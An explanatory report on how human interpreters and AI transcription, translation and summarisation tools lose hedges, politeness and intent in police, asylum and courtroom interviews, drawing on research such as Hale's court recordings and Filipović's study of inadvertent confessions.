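# Pragmatic misreadings by AI in police, asylum and medical interviews

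## How words can be translated correctly and the meaning lost

People who speak one language often have to explain themselves in interviews with police officers, asylum caseworkers or doctors who work in another. Interpreters have long translated these conversations, and software now does part of the work by transcribing speech, translating it and condensing it into summaries and reports. Both interpreters and software can make pragmatic misreadings, which preserve the words or their dictionary senses but change what the speaker is understood to have meant, done by speaking or committed to.

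In an invented example, police ask the night watchman of a burgled warehouse who left the back door open. He answers in French, "Euh, j'ai dû la laisser ouverte, je crois," and the English on the officer's screen reads "I had to leave it open, I think." The translation could pass as correct word for word, since *j'ai dû* does mean "I had to". But *j'ai dû* is also the ordinary French way of guessing about one's own past, and the watchman, who doesn't remember, meant "Um, I must have left it open, I think." The English instead means that something or someone made him leave the door open, so the officer would naturally ask who.

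### What a speaker means beyond the words

Literal meaning is what someone with a dictionary and no knowledge of the situation could work out from the words and grammar. Pragmatic meaning is what a speaker intends and commits to by saying those words in a given situation. Greta Esposito, who studies police interpreting at Lancaster University, uses the related term "pragmatic force" in an article for CREST, a British centre for security research. Her term also covers the effect of an utterance on the listener. Both English sentences about the door are possible translations of the French, but the watchman committed himself to only one of them.

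People can convey something without stating it, which the philosopher Paul Grice called implicature. Suppose an officer asks a neighbour whether she saw a man hit his wife, and she replies, "I heard shouting." The officer will reasonably conclude that she did not see him do it, though she has not said so, because on Grice's account people in conversation assume that the other person is giving the relevant information they have. If the record includes her answer but not the question, a later reader has no basis for that conclusion.

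A speech act is what someone does by speaking, such as requesting, apologising, threatening or admitting. "You should think about your children" may be advice from a doctor and a threat from an interrogator. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a statement, as when a witness says that the car was "sort of blue" or that it was blue, "I think". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that belonging to a category is often a matter of degree and that hedges make things "fuzzier" or "less fuzzy". Hedges do not always signal doubt, because politeness, the choice of wording to protect the listener's or speaker's standing, uses many of the same words. An asylum applicant who tells an official "perhaps I did not explain it well" may be quite sure that the official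 got it wrong.

An idiom is a phrase whose meaning does not follow from its parts: a witness who says that she and her brother "had words" is reporting a quarrel. A presupposition is something that an utterance takes for granted. In Esposito's material, an interviewer asks in Italian what a woman said about Amanda, which presupposes that she said something. The human interpreter asked whether she had said anything about Amanda, and a leading question became an open one. (Human interpreters change meaning too, and did so long before any software.)

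### Why interviews raise the stakes

Friends usually clear up a misunderstanding quickly, because the speaker notices an odd reply and corrects it. In an interview, the official chooses the questions and decides what goes on the record. Esposito points out that this imbalance grows when the other person does not speak the language of the proceedings. The watchman may never hear the English sentence, or may not know enough English to object to it.

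The exact words also become evidence. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, examine what could happen to criminal cases in England and Wales if police use language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. They note that precise wording may be essential to prove an element of an offence or establish what a suspect said on arrest. A witness whose testimony in court differs from the written statement can expect to be cross-examined on the difference. Even if a mistake is corrected early, the faulty draft should still go on the schedule of unused material, where the defence can use it to suggest that the witness first told a different story.

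In the UK, asylum applicants may correct the record of their interview, but they are not allowed to see the AI summary that the Home Office, the interior ministry, makes from it (Illingworth, 2026, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*). Applicants know what they meant, so they can catch misreadings in the record, but they have no chance to catch those in the summary.

### From speech to transcript

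Software may now process the watchman's answer three times before an official reads the result. Few interviews go through all three steps, but UK police forces are already adopting language models at several stages of the criminal process, according to *LLM Evaluation PROBabLE Futures Policy Brief* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The interviewing researchers Milne and May report that in June 2026 the government opened a national centre to speed the use of AI across the 43 forces of England and Wales. Calder and colleagues list fifteen police tasks that forces could plausibly hand to language models within five years, including transcribing a witness interview, translating the transcript and writing the witness's statement from it.

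Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) note in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* that speech recognition, the first step, is increasingly used in healthcare, probation and law enforcement. In the US, a 2025 Colorado Springs Police Department order, *Use of Specialized Axon Systems*, lets certain units file an automatic transcript of an interview instead of a written report if the officer has reviewed and corrected it and the department keeps the recording.

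Harrington and colleagues tested a variant of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on about five minutes of relaxed conversation from each of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, who wore their own microphones in a quiet room. Errors made up around 10% of the output. Most were substitutions of one word or phrase for another, and 26.5% of the substitutions made sense in context, resembled the original sounds and changed the meaning. The system transcribed "I did look at that" as "I didn't look at that", and "both of us" as "both of you". In 57 of the 69 places where the researchers could not make out the speech, the system still produced words. The study covered one system and one group of speakers with regional accents, but the recording conditions were better than in most police interviews. Word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, does not help much here because an invented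 "not" counts the same as a missing "at".

Those errors are wrong words, whereas in a pragmatic misreading, strictly speaking, the words are right. For the watchman, losing his "euh" matters more. Many speech recognisers leave out such hesitations when they transcribe. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) reports that only 7% of the Whisper transcripts in one collection of recordings, used for research on detecting hesitancy, contain any filler word. For *InterView-C* (2026), a set of German survey interviews, human annotators had to add about four in five of the filled pauses in the final transcripts.

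Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026), in *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, tried to measure how much useful information this tidying removes. They trained classifiers to label utterances by speech act in telephone calls, meetings and call-centre conversations, using both full transcripts and transcripts without fillers, punctuation or back-channels, the "um-hum" sounds which show that a person is listening, not that they agree. Heavy cleaning lowered the average score of every neural classifier on all three collections. On the meetings, the best one fell from 0.59 to 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing only fillers and back-channels had mixed effects on the telephone calls, and the classifiers are small and old by current standards. A newer model might infer more from the surrounding talk, but it would have to infer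 the hesitation because the text no longer contains it. Software can recover some of the lost pauses from the gaps between a transcript's time stamps, as the hesitancy researchers did, if whoever processes the transcript keeps the time stamps.

### Translation

The French is then translated into English, which some police now do on the spot. In November 2026 the Delaware State Police began using body-worn cameras that translate speech aloud in both directions in more than 50 languages, including during traffic stops and calls for service, according to Peters (2026), *DSP adds real-time translation capabilities to body-worn cameras*. Police in Calgary, Canada, have adopted the same feature, but the news site Western Standard reports that nobody may use the translations as evidence unless a qualified human interpreter has reviewed and certified them. This rule protects the trial but does less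 at the roadside, where the officer acts on the translation seconds after hearing it.

Any of the kinds of meaning above can be lost in translation, because languages express them differently. French uses one form for "must have" and "had to", so a translator into English has to choose. Even "yes" and "no" can cause trouble. In English, answering "no" to "Didn't they come to the party?" means that they did not come. Esposito explains that Italian speakers may use either "yes" or "no" to say that they did. Translating an Italian "no" as an English "no" is therefore correct for the word but may reverse the answer.

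Esposito's most worrying example comes from running the transcripts of two interpreted police interviews through Google Translate and comparing the output with what the speakers had said. One speaker, talking about a murder, said "it could have been me", meaning that they could have been the victim. Google Translate produced Italian that means "I could have done it." The speaker's next clause, which explained that the murder could have happened to them, was translated correctly, so a careful reader of the whole Italian sentence could still work out the meaning. Quoted alone, the first half would be close to a confession. The example shows that this error can happen, but Esposito gives no rate for it, and two interviews are too few to estimate one.

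Calder and colleagues warn that the safeguards against offensive language that companies build into public language models may lead a model to soften or leave out a profanity in a transcript or translation, and the profanity may be the evidence. They also cite findings that models have difficulty with idiom and dialect, which in police work can mean missing a local word for a drug or for a person's role.

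### Summaries and drafted reports

A summary of the watchman's interview might contain the line "He stated that he had to leave the back door open." This line omits his "I think" and the officer's question.

The largest documented use of AI summaries in interviews of this kind is in the British asylum system. Since April 2026, asylum caseworkers have had a tool that summarises interview transcripts with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tool and that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. In the pilot, the Home Office removed 9% of summaries because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Illingworth reports that 45 of 203 summaries failed later checks. Open Rights Group wants the tool suspended,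 but its report draws on ministers' answers and replies to freedom of information requests. The Home Office has published neither the marking form nor the results, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 45 failures involved a lost hedge or a changed commitment.

Research on rewriting gives some reason to suspect that hedges can be lost. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to paraphrase or simplify single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, and used a sixth model to judge whether the new version sounded more or less certain than the old. Depending on the model, certainty shifted in 30% to 49% of outputs on average, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. In one example, a radiologist tentatively mentioned lung disease as a possible explanation, and the rewrite presented it as the explanation.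 When one Claude model paraphrased radiology sentences repeatedly, the share with inflated certainty rose from 20% after the first round to 40% after the fifth. Human annotators agreed only weakly with one another about which text sounded more certain, so the percentages are rough. Radiology sentences are also not much like interview answers. But a witness's words may well be rewritten several times, from transcript to statement to case summary, and in the study inflated certainty became more common with repeated rewriting.

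In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used a small, older model to summarise transcripts of 74 long Japanese videos about health. The summaries had far fewer conversational hedges, the Japanese equivalents of "kind of" and "I wonder". They also had fewer words of certainty, so summarising removed some of the signs of both doubt and confidence rather than simply making the speakers sound surer. A second model that judged whether the videos were misleading caught 63 of the 64 misleading ones from full transcripts and only 32 from summaries. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of full transcripts, because with them the model called nearly every video misleading, including six of the ten sound ones.

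Police use similar tools to draft reports, and forces differ on whose words the tools may process. In Colorado Springs, officers may have AI draft case reports from recordings, including recordings of interviews, but may not use it for warrants. Essex Police, in England, had by June 2026 tested such a tool only on officers' own material, not on victims' or witnesses' statements, according to the Essex Data Ethics Committee's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2026). Hertfordshire's force went further, piloting a tool that turned recorded interviews with victims of domestic abuse into formal witness statements, according to the Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*. Calder and colleagues note that one of those statements described a woman's height and hair, details nobody had given in the interview.

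### The official's reading

The detective reading the watchman's file sees no pause, no "I think" and no other sign that the watchman was guessing. "He had to leave the back door open" reads as an admission that also gives a motive. If the man later tells a court that he cannot remember the door, a barrister can point to a contradiction. By this stage the losses affect whether the official takes the whole answer as a guess or an admission, and whether the official believes the speaker at all.

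Every scheme described here relies on a person to catch such problems. Alex Norris, a British minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that asylum decision-makers must read all the evidence and that the summary tool cannot decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Officers in Colorado Springs sign a declaration that they have reviewed the draft in detail. The evidence on such checking is not very encouraging. Harrington and colleagues, trained in phonetics, missed several of the recogniser's errors on their first passes, and they cite research in which seeing a transcript influenced what listeners heard. In a pilot study they describe, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns. Milne and May warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, and say that nobody yet knows whether errors compound as an account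 passes through several AI steps.

An Arizona trooper's statement supporting a drink-driving arrest in October 2026 ended with a note that an AI tool had helped to generate it. Henderson (2026) reports in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* that the court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, released the suspect and wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations. Henderson mentions no particular mistake in the statement.

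### Understanding a speaker and rendering what was meant

Suppose that a language model translates the watchman's French as "I had to leave it open." The model may not have picked up that he was guessing. But it might also answer correctly if a tester asked, "Did the man leave the door open on purpose?", and still fall back on the textbook English when translating. Understanding, in the sense that a test can measure, means identifying what a speaker meant, usually by answering a question about it, while rendering means producing a sentence in the other language that would let a new listener identify the same meaning.

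A system can translate well with little understanding of what a speaker means, or understand the meaning and still translate it badly. It can match "peut-être" to "perhaps" without grasping why the speaker hedged, but this stops working when a language expresses the doubt through a verb form, as French does in *j'ai dû*. Esposito's murder example shows only that Google Translate produced a bad translation, since nobody asked it what the speaker meant. Similarly, a model that does well on questions about English remarks has not yet shown that it could translate the watchman's answer into English with its meaning intact.

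## How interpreters change hedges and politeness, and what listeners then believe

Most research on how meaning gets lost between languages in legal settings is about human interpreters, and most of it comes from courtrooms, because trials are much easier to observe than police interviews. Krouglov (1999), an early exception, analysed four short extracts from police station interviews in which English-speaking detectives questioned Russian witnesses through four different interpreters. The interpreters generally got the content right, but they left out or replaced slang and hedges and tended to add polite forms that the witnesses had not used. As a result, a witness could sound more or less certain in English than in Russian. *Some aspects of the role of interpreters in investigative interviews*, a later review, adds that the interpreters also altered expressions of hesitation and agreement.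 Four extracts are enough to show that this happens, but not how often.

An exchange from the O. J. Simpson murder trial in 1995 shows how little has to change. The linguists Mason and Stewart analysed it, and Gómez Bedoya (2022), in *Recognition and expression of rapport features in interpreter-mediated police interviews with victims*, goes through it line by line. An attorney was cross-examining Rosa López, a Spanish-speaking witness from El Salvador, and put it to her that she had been in the United States for 27 years. She answered, "Vine en 69. Haga la cuenta," meaning "I came in '69. Do the sum." Her intonation was that of an invitation: she had not worked it out, and he was welcome to. The interpreter said, "I came in '69. YOU figure it out," and the courtroom laughed. The attorney replied in kind, asking why she didn't tell him. López offered 34 years. (The right answer was about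 26, so she probably hadn't done the sum.)

The interpreter translated an imperative with an imperative and got the date right, but changed what linguists call the force of the utterance, meaning the kind of speech act a person performs and how strongly. The translation turned an invitation into a taunt, and the attorney responded to it as a taunt.

### What interpreters do to a witness's answers

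Sandra Hale, a court interpreter and teacher of interpreters, looked for such changes across whole hearings. For *The Discourse of Court Interpreting* (2004), she used audio recordings of seventeen Spanish-English cases in the Local Courts of New South Wales, Australia. She chose these minor courts because they kept audio recordings, which preserved the Spanish. In the higher courts, stenographers took down only the interpreter's English, so a reader of the transcript could not tell whether an "I think" came from the witness or the interpreter.

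William O'Barr used the term "powerless" speech for features such as hesitations, fillers, hedges, repetitions and false starts. He and his colleagues found that mock jurors rated speakers with many of these features as less credible, competent and intelligent than speakers who gave the same content without them. Hale counted the features in 1,379 answers and reports in *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research* that the English versions had considerably fewer hedges, fillers, repetitions and false starts than the Spanish. The English versions also had considerably more hesitations and grammatical errors, often because the interpreter was struggling with the task. A magistrate might therefore hear the interpreter say "um" while looking for a word and mistake it for the witness's doubt, but never hear the witness's own "I think".

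Those are totals, and individual interpreters differed. Some consistently added powerless features, some consistently removed them, and some did both with no visible pattern. They did not systematically try to copy the way the witness spoke. Hale also found that they tended to make speech more formal when interpreting into English and less formal when interpreting into Spanish.

Berk-Seligson had earlier recorded 114 hours of interpreted proceedings in the United States for *The Bilingual Courtroom*, and she found the opposite for hedges. The interpreters tended to add hedges, hesitations and polite forms of address to the English. In one example, an attorney asks what kind of house it was, the defendant answers "Es una casa chica" ("It's a small house"), and the interpreter says, "Well, it's a small house." The added "well" makes a flat answer sound a little reluctant. She concluded that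 interpreters mostly make such changes without noticing, and that they overwhelmingly regard vocabulary as their main linguistic problem.

Interpreters also alter the questions. One interpreter turned "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" into "Did you make a report about this incident?" for a Spanish-speaking witness. In a study of 1,957 courtroom questions and thirteen interpreters, Hale found that the interpreters left out the tag, such as "did you not?", 52% of the time. Lawyers mind this because tags help them press a witness. The omission can also mislead people who read the transcript later, because the English record pairs the lawyer's challenge with an answer to a milder question that the record does not contain. A "yes" can then look like a concession when the witness was only supplying information.

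Angermeyer (2005), in *Forensic Ling/Discourse*, reviewed Hale's book and criticized it for reporting many percentages without testing for statistical significance. He also doubted the claim that its results extend to any pair of languages, because Hale attributes some of the lost tags to Spanish having no equivalent for them. Both points seem right, but they concern how common the changes are, not whether interpreters make them.

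### What listeners make of the changes

Researchers can't tell from recordings of hearings whether an interpreter's changes to hedges and politeness affect the decision, because they can't rerun a hearing with a different interpreter. They therefore use matched-guise experiments, in which they prepare two or more versions of the same testimony that differ in only one feature, such as whether it includes hedges. Listeners who don't know what varies then rate the witness on qualities such as credibility and intelligence. If the ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the feature that varied is the likely cause.

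Berk-Seligson had mock jurors listen to one of two English interpretations of Spanish testimony that contained many hedges. One interpretation kept the hedges and the other dropped them. Hale reports that the jurors who heard the hedges judged the witness significantly more negatively, even though they had heard the accurate interpretation.

*The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002) reports a second experiment, which varied politeness markers in the same way. These markers can be as small as one word. In an example from Open University material, an interpreter turns a witness's "No" into "No, sir". Overall, listeners found the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy when the English version kept the politeness.

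Among the Spanish-speaking mock jurors, hedges made no significant difference to ratings, and politeness improved their view of the witness's competence and intelligence but not of how convincing or trustworthy the witness was. Berk-Seligson suggested that Spanish-speaking cultures find hedging more acceptable. Hale suspects that these jurors simply listened to the Spanish and ignored the English. For politeness, she thinks they may have been rating the interpreter, since they could tell when the interpreter left something out.

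Her own experiment avoided this by giving each group only one language. She took segments of testimony from four witnesses and prepared four versions of each. Spanish speakers rated the original Spanish. English-speaking law students rated three English versions: the interpreter's words in court, a polished version without any of the powerless features, and an unpolished version that copied the witness's style as closely as possible.

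The polished version was rated significantly higher than all the others on credibility, competence and intelligence. Three of the four real interpreters also improved their witness's ratings compared with the Spanish original, especially on credibility. The fourth lowered the ratings, and Hale found that this interpreter had added hesitant and ungrammatical features that the witness had not used. The close copy received almost the same ratings as the Spanish original.

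That last result is the most important one, because it suggests that an interpreter can give English speakers much the same impression of a witness as Spanish speakers get. It is also the easiest to overrate. Different kinds of people rated the two languages, so the matching scores could partly reflect differences in how bilinguals and law students use a rating scale. There were only four witnesses, and a version prepared at a desk does not show that an interpreter could produce it live. Hale's review also gives only the direction of her results and Berk-Seligson's, without the number of listeners or the size of the differences, so readers can't tell how much hedges reduce a witness's credibility.

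Later experiments suggest that listeners' judgments depend on more than wording. Hale, Martschuk and colleagues, in *The effect of interpreting modes on witness credibility assessments*, used a simulated trial with 447 mock jurors to compare consecutive interpreting, in which the interpreter waits for the speaker to pause, with simultaneous interpreting. According to Delahunty's summary in *Interpreting in interrogations and in court* (2019), witnesses seemed more credible in consecutive mode. Delahunty also lists research in which an interpreter's choice of words changed how guilty a suspect seemed. In *Interpreting accent in the courtroom*, listeners rated a witness as more credible and honest when the interpreter had a foreign accent, the opposite of what earlier work on witnesses' own accents would predict.

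*Mock jurors' perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter* (2022) reports two studies in which 302 English-speaking and 464 Spanish-speaking participants listened to mock interviews with a child of seven and an adolescent of fourteen. Half heard the interview through an interpreter. Their impressions of the young witnesses and of the interviewer differed from those of the other listeners, even though the translations were verbatim.

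### When a change of wording is accurate

Interpreters can also mislead listeners by sticking to the words. López's interpreter more or less did this with "Haga la cuenta", and it went badly. *Lost in Translation* recounts a worse case from the first Nuremberg trial, where the chief interpreter, Peter Uiberall, discovered that his colleagues had consistently been translating the German "ja" as "yes". German speakers often begin an answer with "ja" as English speakers begin with "well" or "um", so a defendant who hesitated over an incriminating question seemed to have admitted everything in it.

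Interpreters sometimes have to leave words out to be accurate. In English, a tag spoken with a falling voice can be sarcastic, as in "You just found it, did you?", and show that the questioner doesn't believe the claim. Hale argues that any Spanish tag would turn this into a sincere request for information. She recommends omitting the tag and opening the question with "Así que" ("So"), as several interpreters in her recordings did. At other times interpreters have to add words. At the Simpson trial, López explained that she had not yet booked a flight and was not going to phone at one in the morning, which implied that the question was unreasonable. Mason and Stewart proposed translating this as "I'm hardly going to phone at one in the morning", although nothing in the Spanish corresponds to "hardly".

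The same problem occurs in real police interviews. Gallai (2013), in *Understanding Discourse Markers in Interpreter-Mediated Police Interviews*, studied five of them, with four registered interpreters working between Italian and either English or Portuguese. The interpreters often dropped discourse markers, small words such as "well" and "so" that show how one remark relates to the last. They also added markers the speaker had not used. Gallai argues that some additions came from the interpreter, while others made explicit a connection the speaker had in mind. On Gallai's account, the second kind is compatible with a code of practice that forbids interpreters to take part in the conversation themselves.

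Researchers need a standard of accuracy that allows for changed words without excusing every change. Hale defines an accurate rendition as one that conveys the speaker's intention "with the same illocutionary force", so that listeners can perceive the message and its author much as listeners to the original would. In an example from Mason and Stewart, a man tells his daughter, who is interpreting for him, to tell the other party that he's an idiot. She says, "My father won't accept your offer." She had understood the insult but conveyed only the refusal, and her father told her off for it. By Hale's standard this is an error even though she kept the remark's purpose, because the other party would not perceive her father as a listener to the original would.

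Her standard also rules out helping by replacing an answer with the meaning the interpreter infers from it. Brennan (1999) studied three sign-language interpreters in Scottish courts, most of them untrained, and found that they sometimes did this with deaf witnesses' answers. An interpreter who rendered the neighbour's only answer about the man and his wife, "I heard shouting", as "I didn't see him hit her" would probably have guessed her meaning correctly. But the neighbour had left that conclusion for the officer to draw, and the new sentence commits her to it.

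Angermeyer accepts that a witness's style affects how people judge them, but rejects Hale's conclusion that interpreters should reproduce it. He argues that listeners who judge hesitant or non-standard speech less favourably are applying a prejudice, and that an interpreter who imitates such speech helps them do it. He also notes that some of what Hale counted as witnesses' errors is ordinary in non-standard Spanish. To match it, an interpreter would have to invent bad English and rely on the court to form the corresponding stereotype.

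This is a strong argument against imitating grammatical mistakes but a much weaker one against keeping hedges. A witness who says "I think it was him" has told the court that the identification is uncertain, whatever listeners feel about people who say "I think". Removing the hedge may raise the witness's ratings, as in Berk-Seligson's experiment, but it also commits the witness to a certainty that cross-examination can undermine. If the witness is testifying for the prosecution, the extra credibility harms the defendant.

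### Training, experience and time

A relative or a bilingual police officer sometimes interprets an interview instead of a professional. Berk-Seligson describes the quality of such interpreting in American civil courts as very poor. Hale, Goodman-Delahunty and Martschuk (2020), in *Interactional management in a simulated police interview*, compared 100 trained interpreters and untrained English-Spanish bilinguals in the Sydney area, who interpreted a simulated interview played by actors. The study focused on how people managed the conversation because earlier comparisons had looked mainly at whether the content was accurate. An interpreter can drop every hedge and still report the right car, street and time, so a good score for content is little evidence that the hedges were kept.

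Formal training does not remove the problem. Gómez Bedoya had trainee interpreters at British and Spanish universities interpret simulated police interviews with victims. When they changed the officers' attempts to build trust, they mostly altered the force of the words, and they also altered the way victims described their feelings. Hale gave a written translation exercise to eleven working interpreters, most of them university-trained, many by Hale herself. They kept tags and discourse markers more often than the interpreters in her court recordings, but still left out many of the witnesses' hesitant features. Lack of time can't explain those omissions, because they were working from a written text.

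*Specialised Experts in Court* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. Fifty professional Mandarin-English interpreters in Australia interpreted a simulated drug-trafficking trial over Zoom, each randomly assigned to consecutive or simultaneous interpreting, and to sound alone or sound with video. Two raters used the recordings to mark each interpreter's handling of every filler, hedge, discourse marker, shift in politeness and emotional or vulgar expression as accurate, partial, or omitted/distorted, making more than 45,000 decisions in all. The Mandarin "wǒ juéde" ("I think") counted as accurate if the English had an equivalent hedge, partial if the interpreter turned it into a plain statement, and omitted if the interpreter removed it. The last two are hard to tell apart, because removing a hedge leaves a plain statement. The raters nevertheless agreed closely,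 with a kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

Interpreters with more years of experience rendered manner more accurately. The correlation was 0.38 for the lawyers' questions and 0.44 for the defendant's answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Training and certification showed no significant relation to accuracy, but the sample could hardly have revealed one because 48 of the 50 interpreters held the same level of certificate and 43 had a postgraduate degree in the field. The paper's conclusion credits both formal training and experience, but its results do not support the claim about training.

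Consecutive interpreters did better than simultaneous ones, and mode accounted for roughly 17% of the variation in scores that the other factors left unexplained. Yi and colleagues report that video made no significant difference, but they give a p-value of 0.016, which is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. It is therefore unclear from this study whether seeing the speaker helps an interpreter.

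The questionnaire answers suggest why interpreters lose discourse markers and features of style even when they know they should keep them. Of the interpreters, 82% said they would reproduce these features. One of the two with the lower certificate said they left out many of the "likes" and "uhs", unsure "if they mattered". A simultaneous interpreter knew they mattered but had dropped some because they went by "in a split second".

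## An accident translated as a deliberate act

Whether a killing is murder often depends on whether the killer meant to do it. Some languages mark in everyday grammar whether an act was intentional, while others leave the listener to infer it, so an interpreter can lose the distinction without mistranslating any word. The forensic linguist Luna Filipović (2021), in *Confession to Make*, describes a police interrogation in California where this happened. A woman had died after a fall on some steps. The suspect spoke only Spanish, and one of his female relatives interpreted.

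### The interrogation

The officer asked, "Okay, and then what did you do with her?" The relative translated this as "Y que pasó?" ("And what happened?"). The man answered, "se me cayó en las gradas", and she told the officer, "I dropped her on the steps." The officer asked where he had dropped her. She asked the man, "Donde la botaste?", translated in the published transcript as "Where did you throw her?" He said "Aquí" ("Here") and showed them the place.

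Filipović calls the result an inadvertent confession, meaning the suspect did not know he was confessing, or exactly what he was confessing to. On her reading, he told the police that the woman had fallen by accident and ended up confessing to throwing her down the stairs.

The first change was in the question. The officer asked about his actions, "What did you do with her?", but he heard a neutral question about an event. As an answer to the officer's question, "I dropped her" is natural, but it sounds more like something he did than something that went wrong.

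### How Spanish marks an accident

In "se me cayó", *cayó* means "fell" and its subject is the woman. *Me* means "to me", and *se* has no English counterpart here. Filipović translates the phrase literally as "it happened to me that she fell". Linguists call this an affective dative because a dative pronoun (the "to someone" form) names the person the event affects.

If Ariel breaks a glass on purpose, a Spanish speaker will normally say "Ariel rompió el vaso." If it was an accident, the usual sentence is "Se le rompió el vaso a Ariel", roughly "The glass broke on Ariel." An English speaker can say "Ariel broke the glass" in both cases. Both languages also have "The glass broke" ("El vaso se rompió"), which doesn't mention Ariel.

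The suspect had said both that he was involved in the fall and that he did not mean it to happen. English has no short sentence that conveys both. "She fell" leaves out his involvement, and "I dropped her" doesn't convey that it was an accident. Filipović (2022), in *From the Crime Scene to the Language Lab and Back*, gives the full meaning as "I dropped her on the stairs by accident."

Spanish speakers sometimes use the ordinary active sentence for accidents too, but they then tend to add *sin querer* ("without wanting to") or a gesture. They use the *se* construction only for things people did not intend. To test how regularly speakers distinguish deliberate acts from accidents, Filipović showed English and Spanish speakers video clips of both (*Constructing causation in language and memory*, 2013). In one deliberate act, a girl pushed her Barbie doll off a bed, and in one accident, a woman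 knocked a water bottle off a messy desk. The Spanish speakers' descriptions made clear which acts were deliberate, while the English speakers regularly used the same kind of sentence for both. The Spanish speakers were also better at remembering afterwards which acts had been deliberate.

The suspect's wording was therefore the ordinary way to report an accident, and a Spanish-speaking officer would have understood that he was denying intent. He may have been lying, since a man who had thrown a woman down the stairs might also say "se me cayó", but the police can only test a claim if they know that the suspect has made it.

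### Why "dropped" was defensible and "threw" was not

Filipović considers "I dropped her" a legitimate translation, because "drop" can describe an accident, such as dropping keys, or a deliberate act, such as dropping litter. Interpreters also learn not to add words, so "by accident" could look like an embellishment. By Sandra Hale's standard, though, adding it would have made the translation more accurate, because it conveys what the speaker meant. Filipović suggests that interpreters add such words and explain to everyone present what they are adding and why.

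The word "dropped" left open whether the man had acted on purpose. The officer could have asked about that, but asked only where it happened. To translate "drop", the relative could have reused the man's own phrase and asked "¿Dónde se te cayó?" Instead she chose *botar*, which Filipović takes to mean throwing on purpose. Asking where he threw her presupposes that he threw her. To deny it, he would have had to object to the question, but he answered it. In the Spanish half of the transcript, he therefore appears to be showing the police where he threw the victim.

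The relative may not have noticed that her question contained an accusation. Some Latin American speakers use *botar* to mean knocking over or dropping something, which could also explain why the suspect did not object to it.

In the English translation the officer heard, the man said he had dropped her on the steps, with no mention of throwing. According to Filipović's 2022 article, the officer nevertheless concluded from "dropped" that the act was intentional, and the police understood the statement as a confession to murder instead of manslaughter, in a state that has the death penalty. Other officers and interpreters later interviewed the man, and none showed any sign of knowing that he had denied intent. Filipović could not find out how the case ended because the data were anonymous, so it is not known whether there was a verdict or whether the translation affected it.

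A direct question about intent would have helped only if the interpreter had translated the answer correctly. Filipović (2026), in *Language and Culture as Sources of Inequality in US Police Interrogations*, presents a similar exchange in which the officer did ask, "Did you drop her or did she fall?" The interpreter again used *botar* for "drop". The suspect replied, "Si, se me cayó," and the interpreter said, "Yes, I dropped her." Here "dropped" is no longer defensible, because the officer had just contrasted dropping with falling and the suspect had chosen falling.

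Adding "accidentally" does not always solve the problem. In the same slides, a suspect says in English that she was chopping cheese, turned round, and her ex "walked into the knife". One possible Spanish version is "Le clavé el cuchillo accidentalmente", or "I accidentally stabbed him." This keeps the accident but makes her the person who did the stabbing, while in her own account he walked into the knife.

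### What a hundred transcripts can show

The 2021 article draws on 100 transcripts, 50 from police interviews in the UK and 50 from interrogations in the US. The terms "interview" and "interrogation" reflect different methods, as British officers are supposed to gather evidence through open questions and may not present false evidence, whereas American officers mainly seek a confession and may deceive suspects to get one. Two British forces and three Californian districts supplied the transcripts, all from closed cases between 2006 and 2016.

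Filipović distinguished confessions, in which a suspect acknowledges every fact needed for a conviction, from admissions, in which a suspect acknowledges only some fact that points to guilt. She counted a confession as inadvertent if the suspect agreed with an officer without showing awareness of what exactly they were confessing to. An admission was inadvertent if the suspect had not clearly made it but the officer inferred it and acted on it. Of the 17 confessions and admissions she found, 11 were inadvertent. Five of these were confessions, four from the US and one from the UK, and six were admissions, three from each country.

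Only a few of those 11 cases depend on a translation. In one American interrogation, held entirely in Spanish, the officer did nearly all the talking and took the suspect's "um-hum" for a confession. In another, an officer said he knew the suspect belonged to a gang, the suspect answered that knowing this was the officer's job, and the officer carried on as if the suspect had agreed. One of the British suspects had avoided saying whether the sexual images he had downloaded showed children. When the officer returned to the subject seven minutes later, the suspect called the material "childporn". He had not meant to admit it, but the officer understood him correctly. The figure "11 of 17" therefore does not mean that the police misunderstood eleven suspects.

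The coding also leaves room for doubt. Only Filipović had security clearance for the whole collection, so a second researcher could check just 20 of the 100 files, though the two agreed completely on those. Filipović argues that more checking was unnecessary because it was quite straightforward to see whether there was a confession and how it came about. It is probably easy to see that a suspect has confessed, but much harder to judge whether the suspect knew what they were confessing to. If the 17 cases were spread evenly, the 20 shared files contained only three or four of them, so most of the agreement was about files without such a case.

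She also had different materials for the two countries. The British transcripts were only in English and sometimes left out up to 20 minutes of conversation, so she listened to the recordings too. The American transcripts were complete and bilingual, but she had recordings for only nine of them.

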